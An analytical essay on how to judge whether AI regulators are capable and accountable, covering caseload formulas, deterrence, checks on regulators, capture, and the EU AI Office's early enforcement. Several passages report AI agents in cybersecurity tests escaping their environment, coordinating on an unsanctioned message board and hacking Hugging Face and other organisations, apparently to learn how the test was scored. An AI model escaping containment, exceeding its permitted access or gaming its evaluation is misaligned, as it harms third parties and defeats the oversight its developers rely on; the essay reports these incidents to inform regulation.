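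Broad totals can also mislead. Chinese prosecutors reported 323,000 prosecutions in 2023 for crimes committed using the internet, but Abbas and colleagues caution that these include fraud and gambling as well as false information. For violations of China's newer rules on labelling AI-generated content, they found three platforms that the authorities had named, plus a batch of apps of undisclosed size. Singapore's published tally for its law on online falsehoods had reached 92 cases and 146 correction orders by July 2026. Abbas and colleagues warn that enforcement is easiest to see where governments report it well, so a small number of published cases may reflect poor reporting rather than inactivity.

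### The backlog test

All these components affect how many cases a regulator can finish, so one test can cover them all. The test is modeled on the record of Colombia's Victims Law, the 2011 statute on returning stolen land. Human Rights Watch's *Colombia Victims Face Reprisals Reclaiming Land* (2013) reports that the agency in charge had received more than 43,000 land claims by June 2013 and had obtained rulings for 1% of them. Acemoglu and Robinson, who draw on the same research, give figures of roughly 450 rulings for 43,500 claims. The agency had begun to examine fewer than 20% of the claims, and one family had returned to live on its land as a result of the rulings.

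Acemoglu and Robinson also quote an estimate by a Colombian foundation, Forjando Futuros, that the agency would need 529 years to process all the claims. The calculation behind such an estimate is a simple division:

years to finish = cases outstanding ÷ cases completed per year

At the rate given above, 450 rulings in two years, or 225 a year, 43,500 claims would take 193 years. Acemoglu and Robinson don't show how they calculated their figure of 529 years, which would require either a slower pace, of about 82 rulings a year, or more claims. They may have used a larger number of claims, because Sur's *La Odisea de la Restitución de Tierras*, an article about an August 2025 conference on the law, says 360,000 were originally projected. At 680 rulings a year, those would take 529 years. Both 193 and 529 years are far longer than the law's original term of ten years, which Colombia later extended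 to 2031, according to SDG16+'s *Colombia's Measures for Armed Conflict Victim Reparations and Land Restitution*.

The agency has since become faster. By the end of July 2025 it had received 166,066 claims, and judges had issued 17,098 rulings. Over the 15 years that Sur counts, that is about 1,140 rulings a year, five times the early pace. Speakers at the conference still expected restitution to take at least another 100 years. The formula gives a wide range, depending on which claims count as outstanding:

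| Claims counted as outstanding | Number | Years at 1,140 rulings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Claims received, except those with a ruling and those the agency closed without registering | 81,770 | 72 |
| All claims received that have no ruling | 148,968 | 131 |
| All claims originally projected that have no ruling | 342,902 | 301 |

The gap between 72 and 131 years comes from 67,198 claims that the agency closed without entering them in its register, which it must do before a claim can go to a judge. Some of these claims may have been weak. But if these closures counted, an agency that turned down more claims would appear to be clearing its backlog, so the test should count only the results that the law exists to produce. Rulings are an imperfect measure of those results. Acemoglu and Robinson cite Amnesty International's finding in late 2014 that a little more than 300 people had won back land,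 but most could not take possession because somebody else was living on it.

Even on the most generous count, finishing by 2031 would take about twelve times as many rulings a year. More staff would help, but the agency also works in the middle of an armed conflict. Between January 2012 and the Human Rights Watch report, the authorities temporarily moved more than 90 claimants and leaders because of serious threats. The director of Forjando Futuros told the 2025 conference that nobody contests the claim in 73% of cases, and that the agency could settle these without a judge. If that is right, changing the rules could speed up restitution more than a larger budget would.

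Colombia's claims come largely from past dispossession, but AI companies keep releasing new models. For an AI regulator, the more useful number is therefore its load:

load = cases arriving per year ÷ cases completed per year

A regulator with a load of 1 is just keeping up. If the load stays above 1, the backlog grows every year. If it stays below 1, the regulator has spare capacity and will clear any existing backlog. The number of years this takes is the backlog divided by the difference between yearly completions and yearly arrivals.

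### An invented AI regulator

Suppose a law requires a regulator to evaluate every new frontier model, and companies release 30 a year. The regulator has 20 technical staff, who each work 46 weeks a year after holidays and illness, so it has 920 staff-weeks. If an evaluation takes 60 staff-weeks, for example six people for ten weeks, the regulator can complete about 15 a year, so its load (the evaluations required divided by the evaluations it can complete) is about 2.

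This assumes that the technical staff only evaluate models. If five of them instead write guidance and answer questions from ministers, the regulator has 690 staff-weeks left and completes 11 evaluations, so its load rises to 2.7.

A land claim keeps its value while it waits, but a model evaluation soon goes out of date, and the company may have replaced the model by the time the regulator reaches it. A load of 2 therefore probably means that half of new models are never evaluated while they matter, and the regulator may not even have a visible queue.

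The answer is very sensitive to the work that each evaluation takes and to the cooperation of developers:

| Situation | Staff-weeks per evaluation | Evaluations per year | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 15 | 2.0 |
| Outside testers or AI tools halve the work | 30 | 30 | 1.0 |
| The same, but staff spend 10 weeks checking each result | 40 | 23 | 1.3 |
| Poor access makes each evaluation take half as long again | 90 | 10 | 3.0 |
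| Tools halve the work, but developers open only 10 models to testing | 30 | 10 | 3.0 |

Halving the work has the same effect as hiring 20 more specialists, and is probably quicker. But the regulator still has to check what the outside testers or the AI tools report, especially if the developer is paying the testers. In the example, ten weeks of checking per model pushes the load back above 1.

Withheld access can cancel the gain completely, because the number of evaluations a regulator completes in a year can't exceed the lowest of the limits set by staff, computing power and access. In the last row, the regulator has enough staff for 30 evaluations but can carry out only 10, and hiring more testers wouldn't raise that number. A regulator with a load of 3 because of access needs stronger powers to demand it, or lawyers to enforce the powers it has.

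Staff-weeks per evaluation is the easiest input to manipulate. A regulator could bring its load down to 1 by testing each model half as thoroughly, and the formula would not reflect the difference. So the load is only meaningful alongside a description of what an evaluation includes. With that description, the same calculation works for the EU AI Office, or for a safety institute to see whether it could handle a legal duty to test.

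A regulator does not become a paper regulator at any particular load. At a load of 1.3, the invented regulator is short of people but still does most of its job. At a load of 3, it fails year after year to examine most of the models that the law requires it to examine, and it is fair to call it a paper regulator for that duty.

### Whether one big case is enough

All of this may be too demanding. A small regulator could win one large case, frighten the rest of the industry and never need to examine most models. Frontier models have few developers, and they would notice a heavy fine for a rival.

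The usual economic account of deterrence supports this up to a point. A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the chance of a penalty, multiplied by its size, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. If skipping a safety test saves €20 million a year and the fine is €120 million, the company will comply when it thinks the yearly chance of a fine is above one in six. A regulator that examines half of all models, chosen at random, could easily convince companies that the chance is that high, even with a load of 2.

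But the expected cost depends on a company's chance of actually having to pay, and detection is only the first step. If ten companies are breaking the rule and the regulator's lawyers can finish one case every two years, each company has about a 5% chance of having to pay in any year. The expected cost is then €6 million, and breaking the rule is profitable. A single case may frighten companies for a while, but they can work out how long it will be before the next one.

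The record on online platforms is mixed. The Commission's case against X was slow, but it obtained binding commitments from TikTok on related transparency problems without a fine. Such a settlement should count as a completion, and it takes far fewer resources than a contested case. Singapore's authorities have repeatedly used the falsehoods law against the same few people and organisations. Abbas and colleagues can't tell whether this reflects selective enforcement or repeated violations. If it reflects repeated violations, earlier orders did not deter the violators.

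Deterrence also can't replace work that the law requires in every case. A ruling for one displaced family in Colombia doesn't return anyone else's land. Similarly, if a statute requires the regulator to evaluate each frontier model before release, the regulator still has to do every evaluation, even if a famous fine deters other companies from breaking the rules.

The caseload in the formula should therefore depend on the statute. It is all 30 models if the law requires an evaluation of each, and otherwise the number the regulator must examine to keep the threat of a fine believable. With the fine and savings above, examining ten randomly chosen models a year would give each a one-in-three chance of examination, twice what is needed to deter violations if every violation found leads to a fine. The invented regulator's load would fall from 2 to about 0.7, and its main constraint would probably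 be the number of lawyers available to pursue violations.

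## Measuring whether anyone can check the regulator

A regulator that blocks a popular AI model, imposes huge fines and wins all its court cases may simply be strong. It is despotic only if nobody outside it could have changed those decisions. A regulator can also treat people fairly and still be despotic. Philip Pettit, from whom Acemoglu and Robinson take their notion of dominance, treats an uncontrolled power to interfere with people as domination even if its holder never uses it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies this to a future AI system with powers of government, and concludes that even a perfectly benevolent one would dominate citizens who had no effective way to contest its actions. By the same reasoning, an agency that is fair only because a fair person happens to run it still dominates the people it regulates.

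Most regulators have some checks on paper, so an assessment should look for decisions that those checks have changed. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or deploys frontier AI to publish such evidence. They call a stopping power that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone had to stop anything.

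A count of zero successful challenges is hard to interpret when few have been made. Suppose companies have appealed against a regulator five times and lost each time. A court that overturned 45% of decisions would still produce five losses in a row about one time in twenty, so the check may be working well. After 40 straight losses, the same reasoning rules out a success rate much above 7%, provided the cases were reasonably independent. Even then, the regulator may just be careful, because officials who expect an appeal prepare better decisions. If nobody has appealed, the next step is to find out whether people were satisfied with the decisions or afraid to challenge them.

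### The main checks

| Check | What would show that it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to a court on law | A judgment that cancelled a decision and that the regulator obeyed | Judges accept the regulator's own view of its powers |
| Appeal to a court on the merits | A judgment that replaced the regulator's decision with a different one | The appeal lasts longer than the model stays on the market |
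| Control of budget and appointments | A change of policy after a hearing, a funding condition or a dismissal | The government uses its control to protect its friends |
| Duties to give reasons and publish | A draft that changed after outsiders criticised it | Officials answer every criticism and change nothing |
| Whistleblowers | An internal warning that led to a correction | The person who gave the warning lost their job |
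| Press and organised citizens | A reversal after press reports or a campaign | They learn of the decision too late, or never |

Judges have more power in an appeal on the merits than in an appeal on law. If a regulator orders a developer to delay a model for six months, judges hearing an appeal on law ask whether the statute allowed the order and whether the regulator heard the developer and gave reasons. If so, the order stands, even if the judges would have chosen two months. In an appeal on the merits, judges can decide for themselves how dangerous the model is. This is a stronger check, but it leaves technical judgements to people who may know less about AI than the regulator does. A regulator can be shackled without merits appeals, as long as judges examine the evidence and people can bring cases in practice, which they seldom can in China.

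Both kinds of appeal favour whoever received the order. Someone harmed because the regulator did nothing often has no decision to appeal against, so a court that hears many appeals may correct excessive regulation but never address the regulator's failures to act.

Control of budgets and appointments is a blunter check. A legislature can replace an agency's head or cut its funds, but a cut large enough to punish a regulator may also leave it unable to do its job. A check that only the government controls may also not help the public. Acemoglu and Robinson make this point in the preface to *The Narrow Corridor* with the Sumerian story of Gilgamesh, the tyrannical king of Uruk. The gods create Enkidu, a double equal to him in strength, to restrain him. The two fight, then become friends and go off to kill monsters together, which leaves Uruk no freer than before.

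Without a vigilant society, Acemoglu and Robinson write, constitutions and guarantees are "not worth much more than the parchment they are written on". They contrast the gender-balance awards that Dubai's ruler gave in 2018, all to men, with the British suffragettes, who organised and fought for the vote. Taken literally, the claim about parchment is too strong, since a court can protect someone who has no public support. But somebody has to bring the case, and the government has to expect trouble if it ignores the judgment. It is therefore worth finding out what triggers each official check on an AI regulator. A legislative committee that opens inquiries after press reports or petitions is a better check than one that hears only from the regulator.

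Duties to give reasons are easier to study, especially in the United States, where agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis by the researcher Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. When an agency cited a comment, the binding text stayed the same about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, which Love attributes to their wanting a record that will stand up in court. A reply to a comment is therefore weak evidence of a check on the agency, but it still has some value because it gives a judge reasons to test.

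Tran and colleagues cite earlier work finding that mass-comment campaigns have hardly any measurable influence on final rules. In a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, respondents valued data and technical recommendations. Citizens who want to change an AI rule therefore probably need an expert more than ten thousand signatures, which makes checking the regulator expensive.

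Whistleblowers matter most for decisions that never reach a court or a public file. What happened to the last person who complained is more informative than whistleblowers' legal protection. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) retells an episode from the Qin dynasty in which the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. He later had the officials who called it a deer prosecuted. This terrified the others, and the emperor could no longer rely on anyone to correct his chancellor. Rosenbacke and colleagues instead use the example of Toyota's assembly lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the factory and nobody may punish them for it.

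Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, divides accountability into transparency, a duty to justify decisions, and the possibility of sanctions. A regulator can meet the first two by publishing its decisions and the reasons for them. But if a newspaper proves that the regulator ignored a dangerous model and no sanction follows, the regulator remains unchecked even though the press has done its job.

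### Who counts as society

AI companies also appeal, comment and campaign, and the largest can spend far more on this than most citizens' groups. Whether this counts as society restraining the state depends on who belongs to society. In Acemoglu and Robinson's 2023 model, the elite are those who control the state, so a company that does not run the government could count as part of society. But *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, an earlier version of the model, has civil society represent "non-elite citizens", which would be an odd description of the owners of a leading AI developer. The 2019 book also places economic elites on the same axis as the state.

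Wang (2021), in *State-in-Society 2.0*, a review of *The Narrow Corridor* and two other books, describes Joel Migdal's view that the state competes for control with all sorts of social organisations, from families to "mammoth foreign-owned companies". Migdal's grouping helps explain why a government can't get its way, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone protects the public, because it would count a company blocking a safety rule as a victory for society. Wang also objects that state and society overlap, since social elites often carry out state functions. This is a difficulty with AI developers, which may advise a ministry on rules while selling it software.

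Acemoglu and Robinson's theory has only two sides, the state and society. The most workable way to extend it to regulators is to treat the companies they oversee as a third. Society then means the people the regulator's statute is supposed to protect and the groups that depend on those people for support. Under this definition, a large AI company that blocks a rule does not count as society restraining the state.

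Someone who has worked for a developer can still act as a citizen, as Jacob Coxon did when he accused AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives" after working as a researcher at Anthropic, from which he resigned in 2026. A campaign group that depends on developers' money may not be acting as one, even though it is outside the companies. Companies can also help to show that a regulator has limits. When a developer sues and a judge rules that the regulator broke the law, the court is the check and the company only brought the case. Anthropic brought such a challenge, with mixed results, over the Pentagon's designation of it as a supply-chain risk. If a developer instead gets its way by offering the official a job, nothing has checked the regulator.

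### Shackled or captured

Shackled and captured regulators both change decisions under outside pressure, so we can't use a record of those changes to distinguish them without knowing whose pressure led to each change.

| | Companies can't steer it | Companies can steer it |
|---|---|---|
| **The public can get decisions changed** | Shackled | Partly captured |
| **The public can't get decisions changed** | Despotic, if it has the capacity to act | Captured |

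The bottom-right regulator may feel despotic to citizens, who have no way to influence it, even though companies find it very accommodating.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the business-school professor David Moss have a stricter idea of capture than most people who use the word. Their definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes in full, requires regulation to move consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. A single lenient decision is not enough, and neither is a rule that companies happen to like. Turned into questions about an AI regulator, this gives four criteria:

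- **Who wins:** Do people who want stricter enforcement ever get a decision changed, or only companies that want less of it?
- **Route:** Did the change come through a court, a hearing or published comments, or through private contact that left no record?
- **Grounds:** Do the regulator's reasons serve the purpose of its statute, and can an outsider check the evidence for them?
- **Cause:** Is there a pattern in the industry's favour, and did the industry bring it about?

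The third criterion needs some account of the public interest that is not just the critic's own opinion. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests taking it from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld if challenged. This works less well if companies helped to write the statute. A regulator could then look faithful to the public interest merely by following an AI law that lobbyists had weakened.

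Tran and colleagues examined one way companies might capture regulators, by overwhelming them with technical information. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI, and extracted the sources each one cited. After adjusting for comment length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and more legal sources. This gives little support to the idea that public comments *alone* let companies capture AI policy.

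Tran and colleagues measured what people submitted, so their finding doesn't show what changed the regulators' minds. Other research they cite finds that businesses have disproportionate influence over final rules. They also excluded 10,452 short comments to focus on the substantial ones. About four-fifths of the excluded comments came from individuals, so the study covers organised groups much better than ordinary citizens. A company that can talk to officials privately also has little need to put its best arguments in a public comment.

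The early US railway regulator shows how hard the criteria can be to apply. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. The courts had limited the Commission's functions, and Olney wrote that it satisfied the "popular clamor" for supervision although the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected the Commission to side with the railways more and more as it aged.

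People have often quoted the letter as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that it records only what one interested lawyer predicted, and is not direct evidence of what the Commission did. The railways had an opportunity, because judges had limited the Commission, and the result suited them. The letter makes Olney's intent plain, but does not show that the railways acted on it successfully. If the Commission was lenient because it had lost its powers, it was closer to a paper regulator than to a captured one. Settling the question would require checking whether the Commission used its remaining powers against railways when the evidence called for it.

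The same test suits an AI regulator that drops a safety requirement after developers object. The developers may have been right that the requirement would not work. The regulator's response the next time the evidence goes against them will reveal more about capture than the meeting at which they complained. Moss and Carpenter conclude that capture is "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional", so a regulator may well resist developers on one duty and defer to them on another.

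### Wills on supervision

Some proposals for AI regulation would deliberately create officials who are hard to check. Peter Wills argues for government supervision, which gives public servants access to companies' unpublished information and wide discretion over how to act on it. The model comes from banking, where supervisors read internal documents, interview employees and can demand changes before anyone has proved a violation.

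Wills proposes in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that legislatures forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports and informal advice. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require modifications or revoke a licence. They would also learn about unannounced models that developers use internally, which rules about public releases could easily miss.

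In the longer article behind this proposal, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Wills accepts that supervisors wield real power, at times with limited accountability, though often effectively. For that reason governments should use supervision only where it is necessary, which means where three conditions hold:

1. No other approach to regulation can achieve the objective.
2. The objective matters more than the risks of giving public servants discretion.
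3. Supervision could actually achieve the objective.

Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three. The first is the most demanding. Fixed rules go out of date as the technology changes, and lawsuits usually come after the harm, so each has an obvious gap on its own. But a government could combine fixed reporting duties, outside auditors and a narrow emergency power to halt a release, and that combination might work even if each tool would fail alone. Wills points out that governments already supervise aviation, nuclear power and medicines, where companies also know more than officials do. These precedents show that supervision is a familiar answer to the problem, but not that it was the only one available. Wills also wants policy to reduce risk without holding back useful innovation, and the more exactly it has to strike that balance, the stronger the case for giving someone discretion.

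The second condition has become easier to meet. When Wills wrote, many of the gravest risks were, in his word, "speculative". Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. But the condition also depends on how dangerous the regulator's discretion is. Discretion is much less dangerous when a court can review it and a legislature can withdraw it, so nobody can judge this condition before knowing which checks will come with the new powers.

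OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. This bears on the third condition. A supervisor with access might have asked about the traffic earlier, because it had no product to ship, or it might have missed the significance of the traffic, as people who knew the system far better did. Supervision can work only if the regulator has technical staff good enough to interpret what it sees, and Wills accepts that the regulator would have to compete with the industry to hire them.

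Wills acknowledges that supervisors might act arbitrarily, defer to companies that pay much higher salaries, or let their remit grow. The first is a step towards despotism and the second towards capture. Outsiders would struggle to detect either, since informal advice leaves nothing to appeal against. A sensible minimum would be a written record of every instruction, including informal ones, which a court or an outside inspector could read. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar record for consequential decisions about AI, showing who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, whether anyone could still undo the decision, and what happened afterwards.

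Given such a record, Wills's conditions are a reasonable test of whether to create supervisors. They are less useful once supervisors exist, because a power that was necessary at the start may later become unnecessary. An expiry date would force the legislature to apply the conditions again.

### The public can check only what it can see

Political scientists distinguish two ways a legislature can oversee an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, it looks for problems itself. In "fire alarm" oversight, it waits for citizens, journalists or interest groups to report them. Patrols are expensive, so oversight depends heavily on these reports, which people can make only if they can see signs of a problem.

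Niu's February 2026 study argues that well-run digital governments may have fewer visible failures without having fewer failures overall. The name "Chancellor Trap" comes from imperial China, where emperors kept the right to decide but depended on whoever sorted and drafted their papers. Niu thinks AI systems are taking over this role, since they find documents, summarise evidence and write the draft that an official then signs. Errors can stay inside the process, so the public hears about fewer of them.

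To test this, Niu followed ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. Niu measured how digital each administration was using a United Nations index of online public services. The outcome was whether a country had any incident that year in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that relies on media reports and similar sources. Niu compared each country with itself over time and used the previous year's index, which left 80 observations.

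More digital services went with fewer years in which anyone recorded an incident. The coefficient was −1.004, which means that a rise of 0.1 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, went with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident. The estimate is shaky:

| Outcome | Coefficient on digital services | Standard error | Observations | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
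| Any recorded incident, main model | −1.004 | 0.498 | 80 | 10 |
| Any recorded incident, logit model | −6.337 | 3.190 | 48 | 6 |
| Incidents per million people | −0.018 | 0.124 | 80 | 10 |

The main result is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. The logit model's result is significant at 5%, but the model can use only countries that had both years with incidents and years without, and there are only six of these. Its coefficient is also on a different scale, so its size can't be compared with the main result's. Digital services had no detectable relationship with the rate of incidents. Niu takes this to mean that they affect whether failures become public, not how many do so afterwards, but it could also mean that the first result is due to chance.

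The measures also have problems. The UN publishes its index only every two years, so 80 yearly observations contain less information than they appear to. The incident database covers AI failures in general, including those of private companies, and it isn't obvious why better online public services would hide a faulty commercial chatbot.

Niu calls the exercise a "plausibility probe" and accepts that it can't rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that capable governments really are safer. An agency that prevents failures and one that conceals them would leave the same clean record. The study therefore offers little more than a reason to distrust a lack of reported failures as evidence of safety.

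Australia and the Netherlands both scored exceptionally well on digital administration, yet in each country a scandal over automated decisions about benefits built up for a long time before official inquiries exposed the harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically raised debts against welfare recipients and left them to prove that the debts were wrong. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag suspected fraud in childcare benefits, and it treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Officials could in theory review each file, but Niu argues that the fraud label was practically impossible to overcome. Niu picked these cases because they went wrong, so they can't show how common such failures are.

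An AI regulator could have the same problem with its own tools. If software selects the evidence for a decision, a court that reviews the file will see only what the software selected. Niu proposes logging what the system found and left out, with a reason for each omission. Judges and auditors could then notice, for example, that complaints from users never reach the file.

Deliberate secrecy creates the same problem. A regulator has good reasons to withhold some of what it knows about frontier models, such as a working method for getting weapons advice out of one, and Wills notes that the confidential information supervisors hold would make them a target for hackers. But withholding information weakens several checks at once, because journalists can't report it, citizens can't organise around it, and a company's rivals can't point out that the company received special treatment. *Regulating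 AI Agents* (2026) describes a milder version of this problem in the EU, where limited public information about AI models and high-risk systems leaves supervision almost entirely to the authorities. Writing about superintelligent AI, Rost warns that checks which look independent can fail together if they all rely on the same ability to oversee. A shared lack of information would have the same effect on the checks on an ordinary agency.

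The usual compromise is to let a few judges or legislators see the secret material. This keeps a real check in place, but a group that small, meeting the same officials in private for years, could easily come to side with them, as Enkidu did with Gilgamesh. To limit the damage, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that secrecy may cover the content of a record but never its existence, and that whoever withholds something must say why and for how long. Under that rule, a regulator could keep a dangerous test result secret and still publish how many secret orders it had issued, how many were challenged, and how many changed as a result.

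## The EU AI Office and national authorities

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can do many different tasks. Their developers have had legal duties since August 2025, but the Office could only ask them to cooperate until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to compel them. Four months later, it has a strong mandate but a very short record, so its capacity is the main uncertainty in classifying it.

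### Powers over general-purpose models

Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, keep them secure and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these harms include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI.

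Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, goes through the enforcement powers article by article:

| Article | What the Office or the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information about a model |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access through the developer's technical interface or to the source code |
| 93 | Require the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
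| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Office can evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough, or if its Scientific Panel of independent experts warns of a systemic risk. It can appoint panel members to do the testing. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before demanding access or corrective measures. If the developer offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. EU competition law has a similar procedure, which lets the Commission get results without years of litigation.

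For Alphabet, a fine of 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion. The Commission imposes these fines itself, which avoids the delays that 27 national authorities have caused in enforcing EU data protection law. The AI Act's 7% ceiling, which some news reports mention, applies to banned uses of AI and not to the rules for general-purpose models.

A developer can't lower its maximum fine by refusing to answer. Article 101 sets the same ceiling of 3% of turnover for withholding information or access as for any other breach, not the 1% or €7.5 million that Christoph gives. The Commission only has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

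The mandate has a temporary gap for older models. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's newsletter, models on the market before 2 August 2025 have a transition period, which under the Act runs until August 2027. This matters little at the frontier, where developers replace their models every few months. The more serious gap is for unreleased models, and the break-in at Hugging Face exposed this gap shortly before the Office gained its powers.

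### Staff and outside help

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff on 28 July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In late September, the New York Times counted about 40 people in the Office's AI safety unit, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The two figures probably describe the same unit.

ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press report from 31 July, gives a third figure of 38 people joining the Office to begin monitoring AI companies. They were probably largely the same people as the 36 evaluators, or they went to other parts of the Office. If all 38 had been added to the 36, the unit would have had more than 70 people by September. None of these counts separates people who can test a model from lawyers and policy officials, so the number of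 testers may be well below 36.

Outside groups want a much bigger team. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). To grow from 40 people to 160 by 2030, the Office would have to add 30 a year, on top of replacing anyone who left.

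The AI Office would struggle to hire specialists even with enough money, because it competes with developers for them. The New York Times found that shortages of staff and money had already hampered enforcement, and that the Office was still building the technical knowledge it needed.

The AI Office can borrow some expertise from the Scientific Panel, which has 60 members, and from Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist it has appointed as its lead scientific adviser. But the panel had met only once when enforcement began, and 60 advisers are not equivalent to 60 employees. Christoph thinks the pool of independent evaluators who could assess a frontier model is even smaller than the Office's staff. The Office can, however, reduce the computing power it needs by testing models through the developer's interface.

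The Commission's team for the Digital Services Act is larger than the AI Office and has more experience of big cases. It now also has a role in AI, because the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, sees the Act as the main tool for risks from how people use ChatGPT, such as those to elections and children. The Act doesn't cover how a company builds or trains a model. Böswald therefore wants the two teams to connect their risk assessments, which would let the AI Office spend more time on the models themselves.

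Access to models may have improved more than staffing. Before August, the Office depended on developers' goodwill for access. According to IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to give EU institutions access to its Claude Mythos model. Anthropic also declined a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Office would ensure it got access, if needed, once its powers began. The Office can now demand access under Article 92, at least for models that the developer offers in the EU.

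### From the first requests to November

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

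*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the EU sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, all of these companies received questions about copyright, including developers that had not published the required summary of training data or had ignored informal enquiries. Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about safety, which covered how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model after release.

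Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers received no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. Such dialogue may save everyone time, but outsiders can't examine this part of the supervision. Virkkunen also did not name the companies that had received requests.

If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine, so sending a first letter takes little effort. Reading 30 sets of answers, noticing what they leave out and following up takes much more work. The safety unit has 36 to 40 people, roughly one per company, though other officials may be handling the copyright answers.

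The Commission began to speak more sharply in September. At a press briefing on the 11th, Regnier rejected the idea that the Act was "just a set of rules on paper" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with particular incidents. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, although its power over the models depends heavily on which versions are available there.

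On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, says the Office sent both companies requests because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The August letters covered the same subjects, so the only new information in October may have been which companies had received them.

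The latest public steps are also modest. On 16 November the Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, on its enforcement work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, again reports that the Commission is questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Public reports up to that date describe questions and talks, but no compulsory evaluation, corrective measure or fine.

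### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its models when some of them escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how OpenAI scored the test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

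Accounts differ on how the EU found out. Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had informed them privately before the incidents became public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The officials were better placed to know, but they had a reason to look well informed. The Office may have had advance notice while Parliament did not.

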